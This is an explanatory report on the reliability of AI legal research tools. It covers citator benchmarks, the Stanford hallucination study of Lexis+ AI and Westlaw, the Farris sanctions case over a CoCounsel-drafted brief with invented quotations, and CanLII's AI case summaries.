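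Free Law Project is building an open-source citator that combines ordinary software with a language model. Gao (2025), in *Building a Citator with AI, A Progress Report*, explains that a program called Eyecite locates each citation and passes the six sentences on either side to the model. The input also specifies whether the text comes from a majority opinion or a dissent, since a dissent can't overrule anything. Gao tested this approach on about 1,000 records, including 149 Supreme Court opinions that the Court later overruled. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model to find more than 90% of them. Its other scores imply that between a fifth and a third of its warnings were false.

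The project's larger contribution may be its benchmark, which more than 80 volunteer legal experts have helped to build. At least two of them read each opinion, and a third decides if they disagree. By September 2025 they had worked through more than 180 Supreme Court cases and 7,600 citations, according to *Citator Expert Annotation Project* (Gao, 2025). Because the volunteers start from the opinions, the benchmark can include negative treatments that every commercial citator missed, which Hellyer's sample could not. It also has an "ambiguous" label for citations the experts can't agree on. The project's citator was still unfinished in November 2026, when Hicks advised readers to use a commercial one in the meantime.

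Commercial developers already report high scores, mostly on tests they chose themselves. In 2024 the start-up Paxton announced that its citator, which has no human editors, was 94% accurate (Legal Tech Monitor, *New Citators from vLex and Paxton*, 2024). Paxton used a dataset called CaseHOLD, which, according to Demir and Canbaz, tests only whether a system can tell from a single sentence if a case was overruled.

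Unlike conventional citators, Filevine's also searches for later opinions on the same legal point, so it can find a decision that contradicts an earlier one without citing it. Filevine reports that its tool found all 14 such conflicts in one test, while KeyCite and Shepard's found none. It found about 94% of ordinary overrulings, but TechBuzz (2026) indicates that this figure covers relationships on which Westlaw and Lexis agreed, which are probably the easier ones. Neither result includes a rate of false warnings. The tool also checks only the passage that a lawyer highlights, and Rizner acknowledged that a user might not learn that a court had reversed the case on another point.

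### What a machine flag would have to achieve

GPT-5-mini's 67.7% doesn't show that it matches Shepard's, which had a failure rate of 33%, because Shepard's editors had to find the negative treatments among all later decisions, whereas the model received one pair of cases at a time, nearly all of them known to be negative. Human editors may also do better on the most serious treatments than Hellyer's overall rates suggest. In the New Jersey test, Shepard's flagged 29 of the 30 cases as negative and KeyCite put red flags on 27. Those cases were easy, since the librarian had found them by searching for the words "we disapprove", but a citator that finds only 21 of 30 invalidated cases isn't ready to replace either service.

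False warnings become a bigger problem when a citator moves from a test to a whole collection, where overrulings are much rarer. Gao's test had about 15 overruled opinions for every 100 others. Suppose a model finds 90% of the overrulings there and a quarter of its warnings are false. It would give about 134 correct warnings and 45 false ones. Suppose the same model then reads 10,000 ordinary citations, of which 100 are overrulings, probably more than there would really be. It would find 90 of them, but if it wrongly flagged the same share of the other citations as in the test, it would also give about 520 false warnings, so six warnings in seven would be wrong. To bring that back to one in four, the model would have to cut its false warnings from about 520 to about 30.

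Whether that many false warnings are acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a citator misses an overruling, a lawyer may rely on a rule that is no longer law, and if nobody notices, a judge may adopt it. A false warning wastes the time the lawyer takes to open the later case and check it. If a miss is twenty times as harmful as a false warning, a warning is worth showing whenever it has more than about a 5% chance of being right, and even the poor citator in this example would meet that threshold.

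But the calculation assumes that people keep opening the later case. Shepard's already put yellow signals on 23% of the cases in LexisNexis's comparison, and lawyers who find that most red flags are wrong too will probably stop checking them. A false flag can also do lasting damage if a lawyer, or an AI research assistant that filters out flagged cases, drops a good authority without reading further. Demir and Canbaz's severity scale doesn't capture the difference between a false flag and a missed one. It runs from 1 for a neutral citation to 5 for an invalidated case, and a four-step error counts the same in either direction.

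False warnings do less harm when the flag comes with the passage it is based on. Demir and Canbaz required each model to quote the text that supported its label, so they could see why a model mislabeled *Kail v. Heckler*. The model had treated a later court as narrowing *Kail*, when the court was correcting a claimant who had interpreted the case too broadly.

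## AI legal research tools: the Stanford test and a brief drafted with CoCounsel

A citator provides a flag, and the lawyer does the rest of the research. In late 2023, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters introduced AI assistants that answer a legal question in a few paragraphs and link to supporting sources. Both companies told lawyers that retrieval would address hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

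Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale found no clear evidence for these claims and ran the first systematic test of the tools. They released their results in 2024 and published a peer-reviewed version in 2025. Even the most accurate tool hallucinated on about one question in six.

### How the researchers tested the tools

The team used 202 questions. They took 40 from existing tests, including practice questions for the bar exam, and wrote or adapted the rest. They registered the questions publicly before the main test, which made it hard to keep only questions the tools got wrong.

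Of the 202 questions in the Stanford test, 80 were general research questions, and 70 depended on a particular court or on a recent change in the law. Another 30 were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 contained a mistake about the law, to test whether the tools would answer as if it were true. One of these was a request for a case holding that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels.

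Lexis+ AI could search LexisNexis's whole collection. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research could search court opinions, statutes, and the editors' headnotes and flags. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, could search only practical guides by the company's lawyers. For comparison, the researchers put the same questions to GPT-4 without giving it a database. Westlaw's tool appeared to use the same OpenAI model.

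An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained anything false, or if it was correct but cited a source that didn't support it. Refusals counted as incomplete, and so did correct answers that cited nothing for their main claims. To count as accurate, an answer had to be correct and properly supported, though it didn't have to cover the whole question.

LexisNexis promised much less, only that each link would lead to a real document. The researchers point out that a tool could keep that promise by citing *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school desegregation case, in answer to every question.

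People scored all the answers by hand. Another person, who had seen only the written criteria, then rescored 48 of the answers that three others had graded. The new scores matched 85.4% of the time, differing on about seven answers. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when graders always agree, was 0.77. Individual scores are therefore open to dispute, but these disagreements probably can't explain the differences between the tools.

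| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% |

When incomplete answers are excluded, nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's answers were hallucinations, compared with about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's. The two tools look equally safe in the last column only because Ask Practical Law AI so often failed to give a full answer.

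All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4. But when the two Thomson Reuters tools did answer, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. The researchers had instructed GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have made it more likely to give a wrong answer instead of none.

The scoring penalized longer responses, because one false statement was enough to fail an answer. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219. If Lexis+ AI had written answers as long as Westlaw's while keeping its own error rate per word, it would have hallucinated on about 26% of the questions. Length could therefore explain roughly half of the gap between the two tools' hallucination rates.

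### How the tools went wrong

Lexis+ AI and Westlaw had access to the documents they needed to answer every question, so gaps in the collection can't explain their errors. To find the causes, the researchers compared each answer with the list of documents the tool had retrieved. They couldn't see which passages had reached the language model, so their explanations are informed guesses. Many errors had more than one cause.

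Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI, 34% from Ask Practical Law AI and 20% from Westlaw. When asked to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns criminal defendants who were mistaken about the facts, Lexis+ AI relied on a source defining "moral turpitude", an unrelated legal term.

Better word matching would not have fixed every such error. A bar exam question asked whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a wrongful death suit over a plane crash. Ask Practical Law AI retrieved guides to motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. The question was about negligence, which a lawyer would have worked out before searching.

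The tools also presented overruled cases as good law. In response to a question about police searches of cars, Lexis+ AI described a rule from a California case, *Arturo D.*, and cited *People v. Lopez* in support, although *Lopez* overruled *Arturo D.* A lawyer who clicked on the link would have found a real case on the right subject and would have had to read it to discover the error.

A citator flag may not help with this kind of error. When Lexis+ AI relied on *Casey* after *Dobbs*, it linked to a later case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, that had described *Casey*'s standard. Lexis showed a positive Shepard's symbol beside *Reynolds*, which was still good law, but the symbol did not indicate that *Dobbs* had overruled *Casey*.

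Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without giving any citation. In an answer about when a court may decide related claims together, it added an exception whose wording appeared only in a Missouri decision further down the search results. The state's supreme court had overruled that decision on the same point. The researchers suspect that Westlaw's software wrote the answer first, then added citations and left out any case with a red KeyCite flag, which is meant to protect lawyers from bad law. If so, leaving out those cases hid the best clue that a sentence was wrong.

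False premises caused the fewest problems, contributing to 6% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI and none of Westlaw's. Lexis+ AI did fail when asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge. It offered a real case whose plaintiff was named William Luther. Another judge had written that opinion, and only one later decision outside the same litigation had cited it. The search had probably matched the name "Luther" and the word "judge", and the model then gave the answer the question seemed to call for.

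More often, the tools corrected the user. When asked for a case in which a government's negligence violated someone's right to due process, Lexis+ AI explained that only intentional acts could violate that right and cited supporting cases. The accuracy rates for these questions are slightly inflated, however, because the graders also gave credit when a tool declined to answer and said it had found no relevant sources.

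Westlaw's tool most often went wrong by misinterpreting a useful source it had found. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of its hallucinations, compared with 28% for Lexis+ AI. According to one Westlaw answer, the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* had recognised players' intellectual property in things they made in the online game Second Life. In the passage cited, the court was describing what Linden, the game's owner, had announced.

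An AI tool can easily mistake a view the court rejected for its holding. A judge usually sets out each side's argument before deciding between them, and an appeals court describes the lower court's ruling before upholding or reversing it. In *Doo v. Packwood*, the trial court refused to enforce a restriction against running a grocery store in a building, and the appeals court reversed that decision. Westlaw gave the trial court's view as the holding. When a retrieval system takes a passage from the middle of an opinion, it may include the rejected view but leave out the part where the court rejects it.

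### The objections and what they leave standing

Both companies disputed the findings, according to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026). Thomson Reuters said its own tests had shown a lower hallucination rate and offered to work with Stanford on benchmarks. It didn't publish those tests, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had used easier questions or a narrower definition of hallucination.

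LexisNexis responded partly by restating its promise when it released a second version of Lexis+ AI in 2024, as "not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". Even that may have been too strong, since Magesh and colleagues mention a 2024 report that Lexis+ AI had cited cases supposedly decided in 2025.

Critics had a better argument about the choice of Thomson Reuters product. The first version of the study tested only Ask Practical Law AI. Its small collection of guides could not answer many of the questions, so it was a poor substitute for Westlaw's main research tool. The researchers replied that Thomson Reuters had refused them access to Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research three times, and that law schools commonly described Ask Practical Law AI as a Westlaw product.

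After the study came out, Thomson Reuters gave the Stanford researchers access to AI-Assisted Research, and they ran the same questions on it in late May 2024. The company's criticism of the original test was fair, but the new results didn't help it much. AI-Assisted Research gave more accurate answers than Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated about twice as often.

The researchers warn against treating 17% or 33% as the share of all answers that mislead lawyers. They chose difficult questions to test claims that retrieval had solved the problem, and only the companies know what their customers usually ask. With about 200 questions, chance alone could move each rate by five or six percentage points. An answer they counted as a hallucination could still be useful to someone who planned to read the cases anyway. The researchers thought the tools could be valuable as a first step in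 research.

The study is also old, so the rates in the table describe tools that lawyers no longer buy in the same form. Thomson Reuters launched its CoCounsel Legal platform in August 2025, and Legal Futures' *As lawyers face AI switching overload* (2026) shows LexisNexis marketing a product called Lexis+ with Protégé.

### What newer tests measure

No one seems to have published an independent error rate for the current Westlaw and Lexis tools. *VLAIR* (2025), a study by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, does not include the two market leaders. Vals let companies withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major company took part and then kept its results private. The published scores may therefore make the industry look better than it was.

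In July 2025, Vals put 200 questions from large law firms to ChatGPT and three specialist tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing who or what had written them. On the answers the scorers received, the specialist tools scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. The specialist tools scored an average of six points higher than ChatGPT for their choice of sources. Searching a legal collection seems to have improved the citations more than the answers.

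A group of practising lawyers answered the same questions using any research tool that didn't use generative AI. They scored 69% overall, compared with 74–78% for the AI products. Some of the gap arose because the lawyers wrote shorter answers and lost marks for leaving things out. Even so, the result suggests that lawyers working without AI often give flawed answers too.

The graders gave partial credit, and an answer could lose marks for an omission without saying anything false, so an accuracy score of 80% doesn't mean that 20% of answers were hallucinations. The questions named the jurisdiction to search, which removed one of the harder parts of retrieval. On 14 questions involving more than one jurisdiction, the average score was 14 points lower.

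Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) is a stricter test of newer models. Each model has up to three hours per question and can search case law and the web. For each question, lawyers listed the points a correct answer must contain, about nine on average. Another language model checks the answer against the list, and an answer that misses any point fails. On November 5, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the 91 models tested, with a score of 55.77%.

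The leading models probably get far more than 56% of the individual points right. If a model had a 94% chance of including each point, and the chances were independent, its answer would be complete only about 56% of the time. Vals confirms that models often meet most of the requirements and miss one or two. The Stanford researchers, by contrast, accepted partial answers, so the drop from 65% for Lexis+ AI to 56% is not evidence that the technology has got worse.

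Every model that Vals analysed did worse on questions that required reconciling several authorities, such as conflicting precedents, than on the rest. Across all the models, the success rate was 20.7% on these questions and 28.4% overall. On questions about whether a rule was still good law, the rate was 27.3%, so the age of a rule added little difficulty. That is encouraging after the errors over *Casey* and *Arturo D.*, although the models still failed most of these questions.

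A 2026 benchmark from Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, was closer to a litigator's work. It used US case law and court records to examine AI-written briefs. According to Hicks, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client didn't need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. Checking a brief's citations against a database wouldn't reveal a needless concession, because a brief can make one without stating anything false.

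Scores from Harvey's other benchmarks are easy to misread. When Artificial Analysis first ran a wider test of legal work, the best model met every requirement on only 14.2% of tasks. Artificial Analysis has since revised the test, and the newer scores aren't directly comparable. For a separate set of case law questions, Snorkel AI, Harvey's data partner, helped find problems that the leading models could not yet solve. A high failure rate on questions chosen that way would be weak evidence of how the models perform in ordinary research.

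Thomson Reuters now has its own benchmark, CoCoBench, which it says examines what a system cited, where it found the source and "whether the source actually supports the claim" (Thomson Reuters, 2026). This is much closer to the Stanford definition than to the old promise of real links. CoCoBench is still a company's test of its own product, so it is no substitute for independent testing.

The newer tests suggest that AI legal research has improved but still produces many incomplete answers to difficult questions. They don't show how often a lawyer using Westlaw or Lexis today will get a false statement. Most test models with general search tools. A commercial product may do better because of its headnotes and citator, or worse because of how its software selects passages.

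### *United States v. Farris*

On April 3, 2026, in *United States v. Farris*, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit described in unusual detail a failure involving two briefs that a Kentucky lawyer had drafted with CoCounsel. Casetext, which developed CoCounsel before Thomson Reuters bought the company, had advertised in 2023 that the product "does not make up facts".

John Farris pleaded guilty in a drug case and appealed after the trial judge increased his offence level under the federal sentencing guidelines for playing a leading role. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, had practised for 40 years without being disciplined. Howe had a staff member upload documents from the trial court to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft of the brief. He then spent six hours adding to the draft, and he repeated the process for the reply brief.

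The judges first became suspicious because the main brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". When they read the brief, they found three quotations that did not appear in the sources it cited.

One quotation, supposedly from the official commentary on the sentencing guidelines, said that merely being present at a crime, or knowing about it, didn't make someone a participant. Another, attributed to *United States v. Washington* (2013), said that "simply facilitating the offense without exercising decision-making authority is insufficient". In the third, the court in *United States v. Anthony* (2002) supposedly found no evidence that the defendant had "directed or supervised anyone else". The judges looked for similar wording in other relevant authorities and found none, so Howe probably hadn't just attached a real quotation to the wrong case.

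The brief also misdescribed both decisions. It claimed that *Washington* had reversed an increase like Farris's, but the court had upheld one. The court in *Anthony* did set aside an increase, but only because of how the trial court had counted the people involved, which had nothing to do with Farris's appeal. The defendant in *Anthony* had conceded that he was a director and supervisor.

*Washington*, *Anthony* and the commentary are all real, so a program that checked only whether the citations existed would have passed the brief. Searching the cited documents for the quoted words would have caught the three quotations, but if the brief had paraphrased the two cases instead, that search would have missed the misdescribed holdings. Finding those errors would have required someone to read the cases and check, for instance, who won *Washington*.

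In February the court ordered Howe to supply copies of everything he had cited and to explain how he had prepared the briefs. He admitted that AI had produced the false quotations and that he had not properly checked the draft. The court accepted that he had been candid, but it rejected any suggestion that citing real cases excused him. It cited Magesh and colleagues when it warned lawyers that tools from trusted companies can be inaccurate.

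Howe received no pay for the appeal. The court removed him from the case, referred him to its chief judge for possible discipline, and sent the opinion to the trial court and the Kentucky Bar Association. It also locked his briefs and ordered a new lawyer to start again. Farris, who had done nothing wrong in the appeal, had to wait longer for a decision on his sentence.

The errors therefore reached a court filing but spread no further. The opinion doesn't show where they began. CoCounsel might have repeated a headnote or other stored summary that misdescribed *Washington*. The search might have found a passage setting out an argument that the court went on to reject, as seems to have happened with some of Westlaw's answers in the Stanford study. Or the language model might have been given accurate text and misstated it in Farris's favor.

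The invented quotations make the last explanation more likely for at least part of the brief, because a model can produce a suitable sentence and put quotation marks around it. But the judges reported searching for the words in legal authorities, which don't include headnotes or practice guides, so the words may have come from one of those. The two misdescribed holdings could have come from any of these sources.

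CoCounsel may not even have searched Westlaw. As the court reports it, Howe said only that his staff uploaded documents and that the program wrote a draft from them. If it ran no search, the model may have described *Washington* from its training, and the quality of Westlaw's collection would have had nothing to do with the error. A record of what CoCounsel retrieved would settle much of this. The court asked Howe how he had written and checked the briefs, but the opinion mentions no request for the program's records.

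## AI summaries across a national case-law database: CanLII

CanLII, Canada's free law database, now has AI summaries of decisions from every province and territory, and its search engine uses them to find cases. A bad summary in such a database can mislead everyone who opens the case until someone notices and fixes it. By contrast, CoCounsel drafted the *Farris* briefs for one lawyer, and the court later locked them.

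The Federation of Law Societies of Canada, which represents the regulators of the country's lawyers, founded CanLII in 2001, when legal databases were expensive. Wallace and Rehaag (2025), in *Introducing the A2AJ’s Canadian Legal Data*, report that in 1999 one publisher charged non-subscribers $1.50 to open a single case online. CanLII had nearly 23 million visits in 2025, according to the Law Foundation of Ontario's *Leveraging AI for understanding the law* (2026). Lexum, a software company that CanLII bought in 2018, builds and runs the site. Commercial publishers had long sold analysis written by people, and CanLII could use language models to offer something similar for free.

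### From a pilot to a national collection

Lexum started in 2023 with a pilot called CatLII, in which a language model summarised a few hundred leading cases. Lexum's *CatLII is Back, Summarizing and Analyzing Case Law* explains that the cases came from four appeal courts whose decisions people had already summarised, so that readers could compare the human and AI summaries. Each AI summary also had a rating form. The comparison and ratings were a sensible way to look for errors, but Lexum's later announcements give no results from either.

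Saskatchewan came next, with money from the province's law foundation. Lexum's *AI-Powered Summaries for Saskatchewan Case Law Launched in Beta Mode on CanLII* said summaries would cover all of the province's case law and legislation, and ended with a disclaimer that AI had written much of the announcement. *Lexum pilot project using AI to summarize cases expands* (Sobowale, 2023) reported that by December 2023 law foundations in Alberta, Manitoba and Prince Edward Island had agreed to pay for summaries too. Lexum's *AI-Powered Case Analysis Added on CanLII for All Case Law* later reported that the summaries covered 213,000 decisions across the four provinces, between 97% and 99% of each province's case law.

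Quebec, Ontario and British Columbia have the most case law of any provinces, and covering them in full was too expensive. Lexum will summarise only about 30% of their decisions, starting with those most likely to set precedents, according to its *A New Chapter Begins for Bilingual Legal Research on CanLII*.

The 2026 rollout was much larger than the earlier ones. Lexum gives these figures for its main collections:

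| Collection | Summaries | Exclusions | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal case law | 503,595 | 3,996 | 99% |
| Ontario case law | 167,891 | 4,205 | 97% |
| Nova Scotia case law | 118,511 | 6,250 | 95% |
| British Columbia case law | 104,270 | 1,017 | 99% |
| Newfoundland and Labrador case law | 14,719 | 116 | 99% |
| Northwest Territories case law | 12,393 | 118 | 99% |
| Yukon case law | 3,824 | 76 | 98% |
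| Nunavut case law | 1,130 | 9 | 99% |
| Federal legislation | 12,126 | 1,187 | 90% |
| Nova Scotia legislation | 5,990 | 39 | 99% |
| British Columbia legislation | 3,229 | 872 | 73% |
| Newfoundland and Labrador legislation | 2,583 | 0 | 100% |

These rows add up to just over 950,000 summaries, but probably cover far fewer decisions. Lexum seems to count the English and French summaries of a decision separately, since the rollout in the three territories added summaries in the second official language. The total leaves out nearly all the summaries from the first four provinces, so CanLII probably has well over a million summaries.

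Ontario's 97% completion rate is presumably a share of the decisions Lexum set out to summarise, since the company had capped its coverage of the province at about 30%.

### What the model writes, and from what

The summary of a decision has six parts: the facts, the procedural history, each side's submissions, the legal issues, the outcome and the court's reasons. Summaries of legislation are simpler, with an overview and an outline of the sections.

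In 2025, Lexum began adding shorter pieces of text, which it calls enrichments. Lexum's *From AI Summaries to AI Enrichments* lists four of them:

- a summary of two or three sentences, which appears in the search results
- a descriptive title, as an alternative to the official case name
- keywords and phrases
- one or more of about 40 areas of law, which readers can use to filter results

More than 83,000 Ontario decisions received keywords in the 2026 rollout, and more than 85,000 received titles and short summaries.

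Pierre-Paul Lemyre, a vice-president at Lexum, told Sobowale that hallucinations would not be an issue because the model used only the text of the case and none of its "pre-existing knowledge". This restriction should make invented cases rare, but a model can still misread the text, as Westlaw's assistant did with the rejected view in *Doo v. Packwood*. CanLII's format may help here because it puts the parties' arguments and the court's reasons under separate headings.

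As with *Casey*, a summary made only from the decision can't include a later overruling, though CanLII's readers can find later treatment in a menu beside the decision. Similarly, if a legislature amends a statute after the model has summarised it, someone has to replace the summary.

Lexum says the keywords come from the document itself. If so, they don't involve recursive contamination. It is less clear whether the titles and short summaries come from the full decision or from the longer AI summary. If they come from the longer summary, any mistake in it could appear in both.

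One to three per cent of documents have no summary. Lexum explained that most of these decisions in the first four provinces were too long or too short. Readers often most want summaries of very long decisions, though this affects few of them.

### How summaries affect searches

CanLII's summaries also help people find cases. Lexum is gradually adding them to the search index, mainly to help people who search in French. The Ontario Court of Appeal writes most of its decisions in English, and lawyers across Canada cite them. French searches used to miss these decisions because they looked for French words in an English text. If a decision has a French summary, the search can match the words in the summary.

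This is an improvement for lawyers who work in French and for members of the public who don't read English well. Bilingual researchers used to run every search twice. But the method also makes French searches depend on the summaries in a way that English searches don't.

Suppose an Ontario court upholds a company's decision to fire someone for misconduct. A French-speaking lawyer would call this a *congédiement*, whereas a *licenciement* is usually a layoff for economic reasons. If the French summary mistakenly uses *licenciement*, a search for *congédiement* may miss the decision, and a search about layoffs may find it. An English search could still match the court's own words, but the summary may be the only French text that the search engine can match.

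The lawyer who finds the case by mistake can open it and see that it is about misconduct, but the one who misses it gets a list of other cases and no sign that anything is wrong. The same thing happens if the model assigns a decision to the wrong area of law and a reader filters by the right one. Misfiled headnotes in West's digests caused a similar problem.

The short summaries add another risk, because a reader may decide not to open a case based on an error in the summary. They appear in search results as an alternative to snippets, the fragments of the decision that a search engine normally shows. Snippets can be unhelpful, but their words come from the court.

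Lexum's 30% limit leaves a larger gap than any of these mistakes. Most English decisions from Ontario and British Columbia will have no summary to help a French search find them. Lexum prioritizes likely precedents, which should reduce the harm, but a lawyer looking for cases with similar facts may need a decision that nobody expected to be important.

CanLII's newer research assistant, Search+, uses the same search engine. CanLII launched Search+ in February 2026 as a free tool that turns a question into a keyword query and assesses up to 25 results at a time. In the Law Society of BC's *How AI is powering legal research at CanLII*, Emma Elliott of Lexum demonstrated it by asking whether a landlord could evict a tenant for making too much noise. Search+ wrote a query with alternatives such as "noise or disturbance", scored each result out of five, and linked to the relevant paragraphs. It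 gave one eviction case a zero because the case was about hoarding rather than noise.

Francis Barragan, CanLII's chief executive, said in the same interview that Search+ "cannot invent a decision". This is because every result is a document in the database. Search+ can still describe a real decision wrongly, and Elliott acknowledged a risk of errors. In National Magazine's *AI tools for case law research keep getting better*, a user of the tool found its descriptions "consistently accurate and helpful", which is encouraging but doesn't measure their accuracy.

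Lexum chose not to build a tool that writes research reports on its own. Marc-André Morissette, its head of technology, argues in *Here's what shaped the development of CanLII Search+* that such tools are not reliable enough and that users can't easily spot and recover from their mistakes. Search+ shows its query, so a lawyer can see when the query leaves out an important word. It is harder to notice that a decision is missing from the results because of a mistake in its stored summary, and Search+ can't assess a decision that its search didn't find.

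### What the quality figures measure

The only published accuracy figure for CanLII's summaries dates from 2023, when Sobowale reported a "90 percent accuracy rate" without explaining what it measured. It could mean that nine summaries in ten had no errors, or that nine statements in ten were correct. The second could leave many more summaries with errors. If each of a summary's six parts independently had a 90% chance of being correct, only about 53% of summaries would have no errors.

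Lemyre's description of the errors is more useful than the percentage. He said the model did better on cases with up to two or three legal issues and could mix up or ignore some issues in more complicated ones. Important appeals often raise several issues, so an average over all decisions, including thousands of routine tribunal rulings, could look good even if the summaries of leading cases were worse.

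The models have improved a great deal since then. Lexum reports that a newer model and new instructions have produced better references, legal language and naming of parties, but it gives no before-and-after scores. It also doesn't say whether it has redone the older summaries. If it hasn't, the database contains summaries of quite different quality, written by models several years apart.

The Action Committee's *Overview of Artificial Intelligence in Common Legal Research Tools*, a guide for Canada's courts, describes another test, in which Lexum ran its AI on 500 decisions that editors had tagged by subject, such as area of law or legal topic. This tested a different feature, classification, so it could show whether the software put a decision in the right category but not whether a summary stated the holding correctly. The guide doesn't give a score for this test either.

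The most recent evidence is a study of CanLII's users by the research firm Lux Insights in December 2025. Lexum reports that users valued the summaries mainly for deciding whether a document was worth reading, and that they trusted CanLII's AI more than general-purpose models, partly because it links to the official text and "avoids misquotes". These findings reflect users' opinions, and users can miss errors because someone who dismisses a case as irrelevant after reading its summary will not find out if the summary was wrong.

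These figures don't measure how often summaries misstate a holding or omit an issue, or how often readers check them. Lawyers could estimate the rate of material errors by comparing 300 randomly chosen summaries with the full decisions. If they found none, CanLII could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%. A separate sample of appeals with many issues would show whether Lemyre's warning still applies.

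If even 1% of the 950,000 summaries had a material error, 9,500 would be affected. The 1% is only an illustration. The closest published Canadian count is for a different kind of tool, from a trial of Microsoft AI applications by judges at the Superior Court of Quebec. Mach (2026), in *Canadian Lawyer survey*, reports fewer than ten documented hallucinations in 893 sessions, again about 1%, though judges may have missed some.

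Most of the 9,500 errors would do no harm, because few people would open those cases and some who did would follow the link to the decision. The harm would depend much more on which summaries were wrong than on how many, since one mistake about a leading Supreme Court case could matter more than a thousand about old tribunal rulings.

From November 2024 to March 2025, Nova Scotia's Court of Appeal tested Lexum's AI summary tool, publishing a summary only after the judge who had chaired the panel approved it. The court has since adopted AI summaries permanently. Mach doesn't report how many drafts the judges corrected or rejected, or whether they still approve each one. The number of corrections would be better evidence of quality than anything CanLII has published, because the judges knew what the court had decided.

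### The label and what it leaves out

CanLII meets many of the requirements for a provenance label. The Law Foundation of Ontario reports that the site marks every summary as AI-generated. The full summary appears in an "AI Analysis" tab, separate from the decision, and links to the paragraphs it draws on. Readers can send feedback on each summary. Keeping AI text separate is much better than mixing it with the work of human editors, and the links let readers check a particular claim quickly.

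The links don't help with omissions, since an issue missing from the summary has no link. The mark shows that AI wrote the summary but not whether anyone has checked it, so readers should probably assume nobody has. If a search misses a case, readers won't see the mark at all.

Some courts have written rules that match the label. Law clerks at the British Columbia and Yukon Courts of Appeal, who help judges with research, may use CanLII's AI summaries to see whether a case is relevant, but may not cite them. This is close to what Stanford's librarians tell students about headnotes. But under these rules, if a clerk relies on a faulty summary, the memo will cite the decision and won't show that the misunderstanding came from the summary.

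Courts also send people to CanLII to check the output of other AI tools. The Provincial Court of BC's *Guidance on using AI to prepare for court* tells people to look up and read any judgment that an AI tool mentions, and recommends CanLII as a place to find it. This is good advice, but someone in a hurry might skip the judgment, compare a chatbot's summary with the one in CanLII's AI Analysis tab, and wrongly take their agreement as confirmation.

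### Copying and the Caseway suit

The label is part of CanLII's page, so it may be lost if someone copies only the text of a summary. CanLII tries to prevent large-scale copying through its terms of use. Wallace and Rehaag, who run the Access to Algorithmic Justice (A2AJ) project, explain that the terms prohibit bulk or automated downloading, and that CanLII also claims copyright in its dataset.

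In November 2024, CanLII sued Caseway, a start-up with a legal research chatbot, in the Supreme Court of British Columbia. It accused Caseway of downloading its database in bulk without permission and putting the content behind a paywall (So, 2026, *CanLII settles copyright infringement suit with AI legal assistant Caseway AI*). Caseway's chief executive, Alistair Vigier, said that he had never seen or accepted CanLII's terms. He also denied using CanLII's works in any way that "masks, frames, or misrepresents their origin" (Law360, *CanLII sues AI-based legal research platform for alleged data scraping*).

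CanLII and Caseway settled in March 2026. BetaKit's *Online legal database CanLII and AI startup Caseway settle copyright dispute* reports that the settlement terms are confidential. Because of the settlement, the court did not need to decide whether CanLII's terms of use bound Caseway, or what a company that copies a summary must do to show its source. It is also unclear from public accounts whether the material CanLII accused Caseway of taking included AI summaries.

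A ban on bulk copying probably keeps some unlabelled summaries out of other databases and training sets, but it also stops researchers and small developers from getting the court decisions. Wallace and Rehaag call CanLII "a barrier to access to justice" for this reason, and have released more than 116,000 decisions and 5,000 statutes as an open alternative. CanLII could reduce this conflict by allowing bulk access to decisions but not summaries. Alternatively, it could release both with the AI label attached to each summary as data, so that a company could remove the label only on purpose.

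### What other publishers disclose

Justia, a free American legal site, publishes case summaries in feeds, which are lists of new entries that other programs can read automatically. The entries in its *U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit* (2026) contain a summary of several paragraphs, with separate fields for the date, court, judge and subject. The feed gives its author as "Justia Inc" but has no field for whether a person or a program wrote the summary, or whether anyone checked it, so a summary can reach other programs without that information.

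This means that a program collecting Justia's summaries from the feed can't determine whether AI wrote them. It doesn't show that AI did. Adding a field that records whether AI wrote each summary would fix the problem. The field would be useful even if people wrote every summary, because other databases could then rely on it.

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters disclose more about their AI assistants than Justia does in its feed about its summaries. According to the Action Committee's guide, which draws on the companies' own material, LexisNexis has legal experts test its assistant's answers, and Thomson Reuters uses human-written tests and an automated reviewer. Both descriptions concern answers produced on request, so a reader can't use them to find out who wrote the headnote already stored beside a particular case, or whether AI helped.

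The distinction between human and AI writing can blur when an assistant uses stored text. In 2024, Perrin, a Canadian law professor, asked Lexis+ AI to summarise a case, and it copied the existing headnote word for word, including the page numbers. When he asked for something shorter, it summarised an unrelated construction dispute, according to Legal IT Insider's *Canadian law professor gives Lexis+ AI “a failing grade”*. The first answer presented a person's work as AI output, the reverse of the usual worry about contamination. A label on the answer as a whole would not have told Perrin who wrote the text. The tool may well have changed since then.

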